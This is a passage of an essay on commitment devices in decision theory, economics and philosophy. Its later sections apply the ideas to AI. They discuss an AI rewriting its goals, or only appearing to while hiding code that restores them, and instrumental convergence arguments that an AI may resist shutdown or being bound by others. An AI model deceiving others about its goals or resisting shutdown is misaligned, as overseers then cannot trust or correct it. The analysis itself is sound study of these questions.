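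A defender of causal decision theory could accept the comparison with Newcomb's problem and conclude that it is rational to take both boxes and to refuse to pay the driver. On this view, the driver rewards people for being irrational, and a rational traveller is unlucky to meet a driver who can see that she is rational and so won't pay. Both sides can agree that, in the desert, it is better to be someone who will pay, but they disagree about whether paying is rational once the traveller reaches the city.

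The reply to Parfit's problem also has a practical limit, because a disposition to pay helps only if the driver can recognise it. A driver who can't read faces can't tell an honest traveller from a dishonest one, so even an honest traveller will need the contract or the watch.

### When others can't see clearly

*Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) shows that a player who can bind themselves first, including to a random choice with fixed probabilities, does at least as well as they would if both players moved at once. This assumes that the other player sees the commitment and chooses the best reply.

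Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even a slight chance of the follower misreading the leader's move eliminates the advantage of moving first. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example. Here the leader's actions are labelled "tough" and "ordinary", and the follower's "yield" and "resist". The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

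| | Follower yields | Follower resists |
|---|---|---|
| Leader is tough | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader is ordinary | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

Whatever the follower does, the leader gets 1 more by being ordinary than by being tough. So if they choose at the same time, the leader is ordinary, the follower resists, and the leader gets 4. If the leader moves first and the follower sees the move, the leader can make the follower yield by being tough, and gets 5.

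Now suppose the follower sees the right move only 99% of the time. If she is certain that the leader will be tough, she will yield even when he appears to be ordinary, because she will assume that she has misread him. But then he can be ordinary and get 6, so she can't be certain that he will be tough. If neither player chooses at random, the only equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player would want to change alone) has the leader being ordinary and getting 4.

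van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that this result depends on excluding random choices. In Turocy's version, there is another equilibrium in which the leader is tough 99% of the time. The follower always yields when he looks tough, and yields about half the time when he looks ordinary. His average payoff is 4.99, so he loses almost nothing from the poor visibility. An equilibrium of this kind exists as long as the follower reads the move correctly at least 75% of the time, and even at 75% he averages 4.5.

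Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found a similar result for games with more players. Except in games with specially chosen payoffs, at least one outcome of the game with perfect observation still approximately holds when observation is slightly noisy.

The mathematics doesn't determine which equilibrium people will reach. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an experiment with a game similar to Bagwell's, in which experienced players did not behave as he predicted. In practice, a small chance of error probably doesn't much threaten commitment.

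A cost of looking may matter more. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, if the follower has to pay even a small amount to see what the leader has done, the payoffs in many standard games are the same as if she couldn't see it at all. A follower who already knows what the leader will do has no reason to pay to check, and a leader who knows this has no reason to be tough. But this result also depends on its assumptions, and the advantage returns if players are less than perfectly rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds that in a contest where the follower can pay for a more or less accurate view, an equilibrium with random choices fully preserves the value of commitment. The incumbent would still be wise to publish its contracts rather than leave the rival to pay for an investigation.

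### When others don't believe it

The rival may see the contracts and doubt that they will hold. If it thinks the probability that the incumbent can't share is q, its expected payoff from entering is (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q, so it will enter unless q is at least one half.

The rival may enter anyway, perhaps by mistake. If the chance of that is r, binding itself gives the incumbent an expected payoff of 3(1 − r) − r = 3 − 4r, which is more than the 1 it gets by sharing only if r is below one half. At r = 0.2, the expected payoff is 2.2, but one time in five the incumbent will have to fight a price war it would rather avoid.

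Schelling's house buyer, who bet that he would not pay more than $16,000, has a similar problem. The seller could find the other bettor and offer him a small sum to cancel the bet. The bettor should accept, because if the bet stands, the buyer will pay no more than $16,000 and the bettor will win nothing. Schelling suggests betting with many people, because bringing them together would be expensive. The incumbent's contracts are harder to undo, since its customers would lose their low prices if they released the incumbent.

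### When someone else has moved first

If the rival has already entered, losing the option to share leaves the incumbent 2 worse off instead of 2 better off. Anyone who expects a threat therefore has a reason to act before the other person can make it. They can also make themselves hard to reach. Schelling remarks that a racketeer can't sell protection to a customer who is never at home. But missing the message doesn't help if the racketeer has already committed himself to breaking the windows.

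The danger is greatest when both sides can bind themselves. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other on a narrow road. If one gives way, he loses 1 and the other gains 1. If both give way, neither gains or loses. If neither gives way, they crash and each loses 10. A driver who is visibly going too fast to stop will win, because the other has to give way to avoid losing 10, but if both drivers reach that speed before either notices, they crash.

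Suppose drivers who can still stop always give way, and one driver thinks the probability that the other can no longer stop is q. Speeding up is worth (1 − q) − 10q to him, and giving way is worth −q, so he should speed up only if q is below one in ten. When each driver has a good reason to bind himself first, neither can safely assume that q is that low.

Schelling describes the same problem in bargaining. He imagines a buyer and seller negotiating by post in a society where a signed vow is absolutely binding. Each may sign a final offer before the other's letter arrives, and if their prices are incompatible, they lose a sale that would have benefited both. Someone known to be unable to receive letters has an advantage, because the other person can only avoid a stalemate by not signing. More generally, the risk that both will bind themselves discourages each from doing so.

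Even after a threat has failed and both sides would like to cancel it, they may be unable to. They may disagree on the terms, and a person who has staked their reputation on a threat can't just ignore it.

### An AI that changes its own goals

A sufficiently capable AI might bind itself by rewriting its own goals instead of signing a contract. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) considers when an artificial general intelligence (AGI) would have reason to do this.

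The usual argument is that an AI will try to preserve its goals. An AI that wants to make paperclips will reject a proposal to switch to thumbtacks because fewer paperclips would result. Miller and colleagues describe an exception. An AI might change its goals if it cares how other agents will treat it, those agents can at least partly see its goals, and it expects the change to serve its current goals better.

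They illustrate this with a game in which Alice can be nice or mean to the AI. It promises her a reward for being nice, but once she has been nice, it gains nothing by giving her the reward. She expects it to break its promise, so she is mean. If the AI visibly rewrote its goals so that it strongly disliked breaking its word, she would believe the promise and be nice. The AI would have to give her the reward, but it would be better off even by its original goals. It could use the same method to make her believe a threat to punish her for being mean.

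Miller and colleagues argue that keeping its old goals and acting as the new ones would require may not be enough for the AI, because others can respond to the change in goals itself. If Alice can inspect the AI's goals, she can see whether it will want to pay her. But Yudkowsky and Soares's answer to Parfit's problem also applies here. An AI that reliably acted as it would have bound itself to act could keep its promise without changing its values, provided Alice could verify that it acts this way. Miller and colleagues say the choice of decision theory probably matters in cases such as blackmail, but they don't pursue the question.

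The main difficulty with the proposal is verifying that the AI has changed its goals. The AI would serve its original goals even better by only appearing to change them. It could also change them sincerely but hide a program that would later restore the old ones. Other agents would know this and trust it less, and the AI might have to use resources to search itself for such a program. A good reputation would also be less reassuring, because an AI that had broken its word could rewrite itself to win back trust.

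An agent can gain an advantage by changing its own goals, but if both sides do this, both can lose, as when neither driver swerves in a game of chicken. If two agents have to agree how to split $100 or get nothing, and one would visibly rather get nothing than accept less than $80, it will probably get $80. Two such agents will get nothing, because their demands add up to more than $100.

Even binding oneself to honesty can backfire. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid only the surrounding fields if he doesn't know which it is. An AI that can't lie will say when its castle is strong, so the attacker will take silence to mean that the castle is weak. Suppose the AI loses 2 in a raid and 10 if the castle is destroyed. The honest AI loses 5 on average, because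 half the time its castle is weak. An AI that everyone knows can lie loses only 2, because the attacker can't tell whether the castle is strong and always raids the fields.

These thought experiments and simple games show that an AI could have a reason to change its goals, but not how often one would. An AI much more powerful than everyone around it would have little reason to do so. Where other agents matter, Miller and colleagues expect a more intelligent AI to understand game theory better and to choose different changes than a less intelligent one would. They therefore reject the strong orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal in any environment. They accept a weaker version, that almost any such combination is possible in some environment. They don't think their argument makes advanced AI less dangerous.

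A series of changes may also leave an AI with goals it would never have accepted at the start. In one example, an AI that wants paperclips forms an alliance with one that wants thumbtacks, and each adopts both goals equally. They then meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goals. Under their mixed goals, the extra thumbtacks from cooperating are worth more than the lost paperclips, so they agree, and the AI that originally wanted paperclips now wants to get rid of them.

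To prevent this, the AI could include in its first change a strong aversion to any later change that would be worse by its original goal. But if this protection also made it easy to go back to wanting only paperclips, the thumbtack maker would have little reason to trust the alliance.

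## When fewer options are the rational choice

Paying to remove an option makes sense only if keeping it would do harm. The harm can come from a later self who would choose differently, from the effort of resisting temptation, from other people's reactions, or from the effort of choosing. The table lists the best-fitting reason for each case.

| Case | Best-fitting reason | What people gave up | Evidence for that reason |
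|---|---|---|---|
| Daily targets in Mysore | Later self would stop early | Half the day's pay if they missed | Strong: workers chose repeatedly, and those with larger payday effects set more targets |
| Sobriety payments in Chennai | Later self would drink | At least 30 rupees a visit | Strong, though the expensive choices rarely took effect |
| Locked savings on Mindanao | Later self would spend, or relatives would ask | Access to the money | Moderate for both |
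| Binding instalments on Mindanao | Later self would stop saving | A penalty if they defaulted | Mixed: savings rose, but 55% defaulted |
| Deposits on smoking and HIV tests | Later self would give in or delay | The deposit if they failed | Moderate for changed behaviour, weak for self-knowledge |
| Gambling registers | Later self would bet | All the legal gambling covered | Good for demand, weak for effect |
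| Removing a tempting story | Resisting takes effort | A small payment | Moderate: about a quarter of participants in one laboratory |
| Contracts for more gym visits | Later self would stay at home | A chance of losing $80 | Weak: about half of those who accepted also accepted a contract for fewer visits |
| House buyer's bet | Other people react | A penalty for giving way | A theoretical argument, not a measurement |
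| Set menus | Choosing takes effort | The other dishes | Everyday observation |

Several cases fit more than one reason. A saver may lock up her money to guard against her own impulses, her relatives' requests or both. Gamblers who join a register may expect to give in, or they may expect to resist but want to avoid the struggle. The effort of choosing is the reason with the weakest support, because none of the experiments was designed to measure it.

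Choosing a commitment device looks most like a mistake among the gym members. John's instalment savers and the patients in Punjab seem to have understood their contracts but misjudged themselves. The repeated choices to commit in Mysore and Chennai look least like mistakes.

### Weighing temptation against news

Restricting one's future options prevents some bad choices, but it also prevents some sensible responses to new information. The restriction is worth having if the expected loss from those bad choices is greater than the expected value of those responses, and no one should pay more than the difference for it.

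Suppose a saver wants to keep $1,000 for a year. If she can withdraw it, there is a 40% chance that she will spend it on things worth $300 less to her than her original plan, an expected loss of $120. There is also a 10% chance that her roof will leak and that access to the money will save her $900, an expected benefit of $90. A complete lock is therefore worth $30 to her. If the chance of a leak is 15%, the expected benefit of access rises to $135, which exceeds the expected loss, and she should refuse the lock even if it is free.

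A bank that released the money for roof repairs would save her the $120 without costing her the $90. The SEED account's exceptions for medical emergencies and deaths worked this way, but a bank can make exceptions only for events it can verify.

The calculation should include only the bad choices that the restriction prevents. A penalty too small to stop her spending just adds a fine to her losses. If the lock spares her a year of fighting the urge to withdraw, that also counts in its favour. When the purpose is to influence other people, the gain comes from their behaviour, as when the incumbent's rival stays out of the market. The main risk is then that they don't react as expected.

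### A minimum instead of a full lock

Amador and colleagues looked for the best compromise between full commitment and full flexibility. In their model, a person divides a fixed sum between spending now and saving. She learns how much she needs to spend only when the time comes, and nobody else can verify that need. By then, present bias also makes her want to spend more than she would have approved in advance.

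A person with need θ spends c and saves k. In advance, she values the outcome at θU(c) + W(k), where U and W measure the value of spending and saving. When she chooses, she maximises θU(c) + βW(k). Her earlier and later selves disagree only about how much the future should count. They agree about θ, so the earlier self wants the later one to respond to it.

Suppose she has $100, U and W are logarithms, and θ is equally likely to be 0.5 (a cheap month) or 1.5 (an expensive one). In advance, she would like to spend $33 in a cheap month and $60 in an expensive one. With a β of 0.6 and no restriction, she would spend $45 or $71 instead. But if she can spend only $33 or $60, she will do what she planned. In a cheap month she would like to spend more than $33, but $60 is too much even with her present bias.

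This stops working if β is below about 0.58, because she would then choose $60 in a cheap month too. At a β of 0.45, the best menu partly accommodates temptation by offering $41 and $64. When β is a third or less, the loss from getting her to choose differently in the two months exceeds the benefit, so the best menu has a single amount, $50.

Needs usually vary by degrees. Amador and colleagues conclude that the best menu then always includes a minimum level of saving, provided there is some limit to how great the need can be. In the example, even the greatest need justifies spending only $60, so a later self who wants to spend more is wrong whatever the news. The best minimum is stricter than this. It is the amount she would want to save if her need were the average of the needs at which the rule binds. If θ is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1.5, the results are:

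| β | Minimum saving out of $100 | How often the minimum binds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $42 | 27% of the time |
| 0.8 | $44 | 50% |
| 0.7 | $46 | 69% |
| 0.6 | $48 | 86% |
| 0.5 | $50 | always |

Stronger temptation raises the minimum only slightly here, but makes it bind much more often.

A minimum with complete freedom above it is the best menu only if F(θ) + (1 − β)θf(θ) never falls as θ rises towards the level at which the minimum starts to bind, where F(θ) is the probability that the need is θ or less and f(θ) is its density. Roughly, this means that greater needs must not become rare too quickly. If they do, she does better by also removing some of the middle options, because she will then move down to the next lower amount of spending more often than up to the next higher one. When present bias is mild, nearly every distribution meets the condition.

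People can set their own minimum by putting money in a locked account like SEED. Many banks instead charge a penalty for early withdrawal. A penalty can discourage someone who merely feels like spending, while someone with an urgent need can still pay it and get the money. Amador and colleagues had concluded that the best contract never wastes the saver's money in this way if there are only two levels of need. Ambrus and Egorov corrected this and showed that withdrawal penalties can be part of the best contract in the same model.

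### Which self to trust

These calculations give more weight to a person's preferences when planning than to their preferences when later choosing. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Their case is easier than most because the goddess Circe has warned Ulysses about the Sirens, so when he gives his orders he has good information about what the song will do to him.

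O'Donoghue and Rabin's long-run perspective measures welfare by the planning self's preferences. By that standard, people who predict their own behaviour correctly are never worse off for choosing a commitment contract. Bryan and colleagues describe two other approaches. Gul and Pesendorfer treat both the wish to restrict options and the later choice as right in their circumstances. A diner who gives in to cake is making the best choice from a menu that makes resisting hard, and she was also right to want a shorter menu. The other approach counts a restriction as an improvement only if every self prefers it.

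The earlier task takes effort worth 6 on Tuesday and brings a benefit worth 10 on Wednesday. For someone with a β of 0.5, a contract to do it is worth 2 on Monday but −1 on Tuesday, so Tuesday's self would veto it. Adding up the selves' well-being gives 10 − 6 = 4, which favours the contract. Treating the selves equally can therefore lead to opposite conclusions, depending on whether each has a veto.

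Giving each self a veto rules out fewer contracts when the same choice keeps coming up. Suppose she could do a task like this on both Tuesday and Wednesday, with each benefit arriving the next day. On Tuesday, a contract covering both days is worth −6 + 0.5 × (10 − 6) + 0.5 × 10 = 1. On Wednesday, it is worth 10 − 6 + 5 = 9 compared with never having had a contract. None of her selves would veto it, although Tuesday's self would prefer a contract that started on Wednesday. In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, Andreou gives saving for retirement as a similar example. Each self would rather leave the saving to the others, but all of them would rather everyone saved a little than nobody saved at all.

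People may also bind themselves when they are in no state to plan. *The odyssey of Jon Elster* (O'Leary, 1987) describes how the philosopher Jon Elster treated Ulysses at the mast as a model of imperfect rationality, in which people who can't rely on their will take sensible precautions. *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (Elster, 2003) later examined ambiguities in this idea, including the traditional claim that people bind themselves in a cold moment to prevent hot decisions. For example, according to Seneca, Julius Caesar burned letters that would have shown who had sided with his enemy Pompey, so that they could not make him angry. A gambler who chooses a lifetime ban minutes after a heavy loss does the reverse, because a hot decision then restricts many cold ones. Such a ban may still be wise, but calling it a commitment device doesn't show that it is.

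### Better information and changed values

When the later self is better informed, it helps to ask whether the planner would still want the restriction if she knew what the later self will know. Bryan and colleagues' runner probably wouldn't want it if she knew her knee would be sore by mile six. A rickshaw driver who wants a drink in the evening may have learned nothing since the morning, so there is a stronger case for holding him to his earlier decision. Bryan and colleagues point out that choices alone can't show which self is better informed, and they suggest using psychological evidence as well.

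Information can't settle a disagreement about values. Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates and fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document giving the land to the peasants. He can revoke it only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. Years later he may remember everything he believed and disagree with it. *Contract & the Problem of Fickle People* (Bagchi, 2018) gives a more ordinary example, in which someone agrees not to disparage an employer and later comes to hold strong views about it.

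The planner's claim is stronger when the change in preference is temporary. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Practical Rationality and Preference*, the philosopher Claire Finkelstein argues that people can have reason to resist a passing preference just because they will regret giving in, even if they made no plan beforehand. If a person wants the same thing before and after a lapse, the planner's authority doesn't depend only on having come first. The Russian may never regret changing his mind, so the young man's only advantages are that he decided earlier and that his ideals may have been better. Better ideals are a moral reason to give away the land, and they would be just as good a reason if the older man had held them.

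Similar questions arise about what Andreou calls Ulysses contracts, which philosophers mostly discuss in connection with mental illness. A patient may authorise treatment in advance and ask doctors to ignore any later refusal. The case for following her earlier instruction is fairly strong if she has been ill before and was glad of the treatment once she recovered, but much weaker if she has come to reject it while well.

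### Carrying out the plan without a device

Someone who could stick to a good plan would have no reason to pay for a restriction. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) gives the example of a person who wants to watch one episode of a TV show during her coffee break. After the first episode she will want a second, which would leave her work unfinished, and afterwards she would wish she had stopped at one. If she expects to give in, her best choice is to watch nothing, even though at every point she would rather watch one episode than none.

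The philosophers Edward McClennen and David Gauthier argue that a rational person can be resolute, meaning that she makes a good plan and carries it out even if by then she would prefer something else. According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, McClennen requires that she be able to defend the plan both when she makes it and when she acts on it. A plan to watch one episode seems to qualify, since at both times she prefers it to watching none. Andreou suggests that if rational people can be resolute, paying for a commitment device may be "needlessly roundabout".

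In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier argues for this with a story about two farmers. One needs help with his harvest next week, and his neighbour will need help a week later. The first farmer is about to retire to Florida, so returning the favour will bring him no benefit. Like Parfit's stranded traveller, he can't make a believable promise if at every moment he does what is best from then on, so both farmers harvest alone. Gauthier concludes that the farmer should follow the best course of action he can choose as a whole. He can't choose, as a whole, to make a sincere promise and then break it, because a sincere promise includes the intention to keep it.

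Gauthier's test is whether a person will do better by carrying out the plan than if they had never made one. The TV watcher passes, since she would otherwise have seen nothing. But someone facing the single task on Tuesday fails, because doing it is by then worth −1, and she would have had 0 without a plan. Gauthier's argument gives her no reason to go through with it, so on Monday she still has reason to pay up to 2 for a device. Resolute choice can therefore replace some commitment devices but not all.

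Critics object that resolute choice asks people to act against their present preferences. Once the first episode is over, the viewer would rather watch two than one, and what she wanted earlier may seem irrelevant. Gauthier replies that people who always reason this way do worse by their own standards, because they never get the neighbour's help.

*Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* argues that this reply may work for the farmer but fails for the viewer. The farmer's preferences never change, so they provide a fixed standard for judging ways of deciding. The viewer's preferences after the first episode favor a way of deciding that lets her watch two. By 1997, Gauthier had doubts about extending his argument to temptation, because people don't relate to their past selves as they do to other people. The paper suggests that the viewer's preferences after the first episode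 may not reflect what she has reason to do. If so, she should stop because finishing her work matters more, and explaining this takes no special theory of resolute choice.

Resoluteness has a large advantage over a lock because Gauthier allows people to change their minds if the situation turns out differently from what they expected. A resolute saver could still use her money to mend the roof. But she has to judge whether a reason for changing her mind is good enough, and someone who wants to watch a second episode can usually find a reason to. For people who know they will give in, advice to be resolute is a poor substitute for a commitment device.

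### When outside restrictions weaken self-control

Bernheim, Ray and Yeltekin (2013), in *Poverty and Self-Control*, explain how people can control themselves without acting against their present preferences. They build on Ainslie's idea of personal rules, such as "never eat dessert", which work because people expect one lapse to lead to others. In the two-day example, suppose she believes that if she skips Tuesday's task, she will skip Wednesday's too. On Tuesday, doing both is worth 1 and skipping both is worth 0, so she wants to start.

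Now suppose a contract forces her to do Wednesday's task whatever happens. Skipping Tuesday's no longer puts Wednesday's at risk, so on Tuesday she compares −1 with 0 and skips it. The contract has protected one day's work but removed her reason to do the other's. (The example takes for granted that she will keep her rule on Wednesday. Bernheim and colleagues assume an indefinite future, so there is always another day at stake.)

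Bernheim and colleagues model a present-biased person whose wealth cannot fall below a floor that depends on how much they can borrow. If the person breaks their saving rule, they go on a spending spree before returning to a better plan. Fear of the spree keeps them saving, but only if they have enough wealth above the floor for it to do real damage. The researchers prove that, when present bias is neither too mild nor too severe, people close to the floor inevitably spend down to it, while those with enough wealth can keep saving indefinitely.

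Whether a person can save depends on the ratio of their wealth to the floor. Suppose people below twice the floor always spend down to it, and people above three times the floor can always keep saving. A woman with $400 and a floor of $100 has four times the floor, so she can save by following her own rule. If she locks up enough money to raise the floor to $250, she has only 1.6 times the floor and will spend everything that isn't locked.

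The model therefore predicts that people with little wealth relative to their credit limits will want locks, while richer people may avoid them even if they want to save. This could be one reason commitment devices are rare outside experiments. It also implies that easier borrowing, which lowers the floor, will help some people start saving and let others go further into debt.

Bernheim and colleagues suggest an account that locks savings until they reach a target and then releases all of them. The lock would protect people while they have too little saved to rely on their own rules, and would end once it might hinder them. In the simplest version of the model, letting people commit to each contribution one period ahead would work better. The target account becomes more attractive when needs are unpredictable, because people can't adjust fixed contributions in response. SEED offered this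 kind of lock, but too few clients reached their target amount in the first year to show whether people keep saving after the lock ends.

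## Does almost every goal favour keeping options open?

A present-biased saver may want to give up the option of withdrawing her money, and a firm facing a new rival may want to give up the option of sharing its market. Both cases seem to contradict the claim, central to some arguments about advanced AI, that almost any goal gives an agent reason to keep its options open. If the claim is right, even an AI with a harmless goal may resist being switched off, because it can't pursue that goal once it is off.

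### The claim and its exceptions

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will try to protect themselves, acquire resources and prevent changes to their goals. He called these tendencies drives, meaning they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. A later post, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), gives the example of a chess-playing robot. It needs computing power to choose its moves, and money would buy it chess books and tutoring, so it has reason to get more of both even if it cares only about chess.

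Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, used the term instrumental convergence for the general idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate goals. An AI might want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, but it will count more of them if it survives. An agent can pursue these intermediate goals without any urge to do so, much as people file tax returns to stay out of trouble. Bostrom listed survival, preserving one's final goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Later writers often add keeping options open, which survival and resources both help with.

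Both writers allow exceptions. Omohundro expected almost all systems to protect their goals, but discussed a few that would want to modify them. Bostrom gives several reasons why an agent might change its goals. It may want others to see that it will honour its commitments, so that they will make deals with it. Others may care which goals it has, and it may want to please or frustrate them. It may also want to become more compassionate as an end in itself, or find that part of its goals takes more resources to store than it is likely to be worth.

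In a footnote, Bostrom adds that even an agent with no rivals might not develop a useful technology because it had earlier committed not to. He also warns that powerful competitors would complicate the reasons on his list in ways that nobody fully understands. Bostrom therefore recognised commitment as an exception early on, but he did not work out how large an exception it is.

### Counting goals

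*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of the claim that almost every goal favours keeping options open. It considers an agent that moves among a finite number of states, each with a reward, and works out which behaviour is best for most ways of assigning those rewards.

Suppose a robot can settle permanently in the study, the kitchen or a switched-off state, and its goal is to maximise only its long-run average reward. The three rewards are 1, 2 and 3 in some order, which gives six possible assignments. Staying on is best in four of them and being off in two. With 999 places to settle and one off state, being off would be best in only one assignment in a thousand.

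Turner and colleagues apply this reasoning to Pac-Man. In one position, if the player goes left, a ghost kills them and the game ends in a single "game over" state, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible end states. Most ways of assigning rewards therefore favour staying alive, including many that have nothing to do with the game's normal score.

A related result holds however impatient the agent is. Suppose it chooses between two rooms, each with two spots. In the right-hand room it can stay in either spot or move back and forth. In the left-hand room it can stay in only one of the spots. Everything it could do on the left has a counterpart on the right, so for any rewards that make the left-hand room better, swapping the two rooms' rewards makes the right-hand room better. The reverse isn't always true, because the right-hand room has a second spot where the agent can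 stay. The right-hand room is therefore best for more assignments of rewards than the left-hand one.

Turner and colleagues define an agent's power as how well it can do on average across possible rewards. If each state's reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state averages 1/2, while an agent that can settle in the better of two states averages 2/3.

"Most" here means most rearrangements of a given set of rewards, not most AI systems that people will build. Designers try to choose good rewards, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, but Turner and colleagues think it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage power-seeking. Their results also apply only to agents that behave optimally in finite environments, and only where the larger set of possibilities contains a copy of the smaller one. Even then, the agent may not gather power along the way,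 and they give an example in which doing so would be a detour for most reward functions.

### Larger sets of prospects

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes fewer assumptions about what the agent wants. He represents its situation as a tree of choices and chance events with a finite number of possible outcomes. Each plan assigns a probability to every outcome, and he calls this distribution a lottery. In his simplest definition, one position gives more power than another if it offers every lottery the other offers and at least one more.

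This adds probability to the basic argument that a larger menu can't be worse. Suppose one position lets an agent secure outcome x or y, while another lets it secure x, y or z, and each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite. One third of the time its favourite is z, so it picks the larger menu. Otherwise it has no preference between the menus, and Tarsney assumes that it then chooses at random. It therefore picks the larger menu two thirds of the time.

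If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent can do slightly better whatever its goal, so it chooses the larger set with probability 1. Survival usually has this advantage over death, because a dead agent has only one lottery left, and it could have had roughly the same one by staying alive and doing nothing.

Few real choices are this simple, as Tarsney says, because most of them open some possibilities and close others. Suppose there are three outcomes, and an agent can have either a veto or a boost. The veto lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other two equally likely. The boost lets it raise any one outcome to 60%, leaving the others at 20% each. An agent that likes two outcomes and hates the third prefers the veto, which guarantees an outcome it likes, while the boost gives only an 80% chance of one. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers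 the boost, which gives a 60% chance of getting it instead of 50%. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can avoid this problem unless we know more about where the agent's goals come from.

He also assumes that agents are "certain that their utilities will not change over time" and expect to keep choosing whatever has the highest expected utility. His trees contain the agent's choices and chance events with fixed probabilities, but no other agents who react to the options it has. Utility depends only on the final outcome, so resisting an option and working out the best plan take no effort. These conditions exclude all the usual reasons for paying to remove one's own options.

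### Available acts and securable outcomes

An agent that meets these conditions never has a reason to pay to lose an option, so the commitment cases don't weaken the claim for such an agent.

An agent that expects its preferences to change can do better with fewer options. In the earlier example, a task takes effort on Tuesday and brings its benefit on Wednesday. On Monday, a person with a β of 0.5 wants to do the task but knows she will skip it. Without a contract, she can do it or skip it on Tuesday, and she will skip it. A contract that forces her to do the task leaves her only the option she wants on Monday.

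An available act is something the agent will be able to do later. A securable outcome is one the agent can bring about by acting now, given how its later self and everyone else will respond. For a stable agent whose surroundings don't react, adding available acts never shrinks the set of securable outcomes. The person with the task has more available acts on Monday without the contract, but she can secure the outcome she wants only with the contract.

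An act's outcome can also depend on how other people react. The table uses the earlier example of an incumbent firm that can either share its market with a rival or fight a price war.

| How the rival decides | What the incumbent can secure if it can share or fight | What it can secure if it can only fight |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin, whatever the incumbent has signed | An even chance of having the market to itself, with either sharing or a price war otherwise | An even chance of having the market to itself, with a price war otherwise |
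| Enters only if it expects to gain | Sharing or a price war | The market to itself |

If the rival tosses a coin, the larger menu offers everything the smaller one does, and giving up the option to share reduces the incumbent's expected payoff from 2 to 1. If the rival thinks ahead, the smaller menu offers an outcome that the larger one doesn't, and giving up the option raises the payoff from 1 to 3. Tarsney's theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to this second case because neither set of securable outcomes contains the other.

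An agent can even have reason to avoid free information. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines an AI called Sia that wants only paperclips and will soon choose whether to hand one over. A predictor that is never wrong has already given her 100 paperclips if it expected her to hand one over, and none if it didn't. Before she chooses, the predictor will tell her what it expected, unless she gives up 90 paperclips to avoid hearing it.

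Sia chooses whichever act she would be gladdest to learn she had chosen. If she doesn't know the prediction, she hands over one paperclip, because learning that she does so would mean that she has been given 100 paperclips. Once she knows the prediction, handing one over would only leave her with one fewer, so she will refuse. The predictor will have foreseen this and given her nothing. She therefore does better to give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction, which leaves her with 100 − 90 − 1 = 9. If she could bind herself to hand over the one paperclip, she would end up with 99.

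Sia's goal never changes, but the predictor responds to what she would do. Tarsney argues that free information can only increase an agent's power, because the agent can always ignore it. Bostrom points out that the standard result about the value of information assumes that other agents can't see into the agent receiving it. Sia's predictor can, which is why she would pay to avoid the information.

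### Is binding a way of keeping options open?

A defender of the claim could reply that Ulysses did not reduce his options in the sense that matters. He gave up the ability to steer towards the Sirens but gained the ability to hear them and survive. The rope also gave him an extra option, because it let him sail past tied up as well as free.

On this view, the claim is about the outcomes an agent can secure, and commitment devices support it. The firm signs its contracts and the saver locks her account to make possible outcomes that weren't possible before. This view also explains why an agent that binds itself may still object when others bind it. For example, an AI that would give up an option to win someone's trust might resist losing the same option for a purpose it doesn't share.

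However, having a commitment device available isn't always an advantage. More than half of the people who accepted binding instalments on Mindanao defaulted and paid a penalty, and many would have been better off without the offer. In the game of chicken, if both drivers can commit to not swerving, they may both do so and crash. The defender can account for these effects by saying that a device increases an agent's options only if the agent can secure more with it, given the agent's own mistakes and other people's reactions.

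The more of these effects the definition includes, the closer the claim comes to being true by definition. Gallow warns that if power means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without cost, it is obviously useful to have, but so are free birthday candles. If power means having more options, he is less sure that it is always useful, because choosing among many options takes effort and people may resent someone who has far more options than they do.

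Tarsney replies to this warning that his definitions don't mention the agent's ends, so his results are proper theorems, even if some are elementary. That is a good answer for his trees, in which an observer can list the lotteries a position offers without knowing what the agent wants. Once other agents react, this is often impossible. If the incumbent enjoyed price wars, its rival would stay away even without contracts, so an observer has to know what the incumbent wants to work out what the incumbent can secure.

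This is a serious loss, because the claim was meant to help us predict what agents will do without knowing their goals. An observer might be confident that an agent wants to be able to secure good outcomes and still not know whether it will keep a particular act available or pay to remove it.

### Preserving goals or preserving options

Bostrom expects agents to preserve their goals because an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if it still has it later. Preserving goals often preserves options too. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia can keep her present desires and then choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that will make her choose a. If she cares only about which of the two she gets, changing her desires can never help her, and it will hurt her if she prefers b.

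Gallow then lets Sia also care about whether her desires change. She now compares one result of changing with the better of two results of not changing. If we know nothing about how much she values each of the three results, she has a two-in-three chance of keeping her desires.

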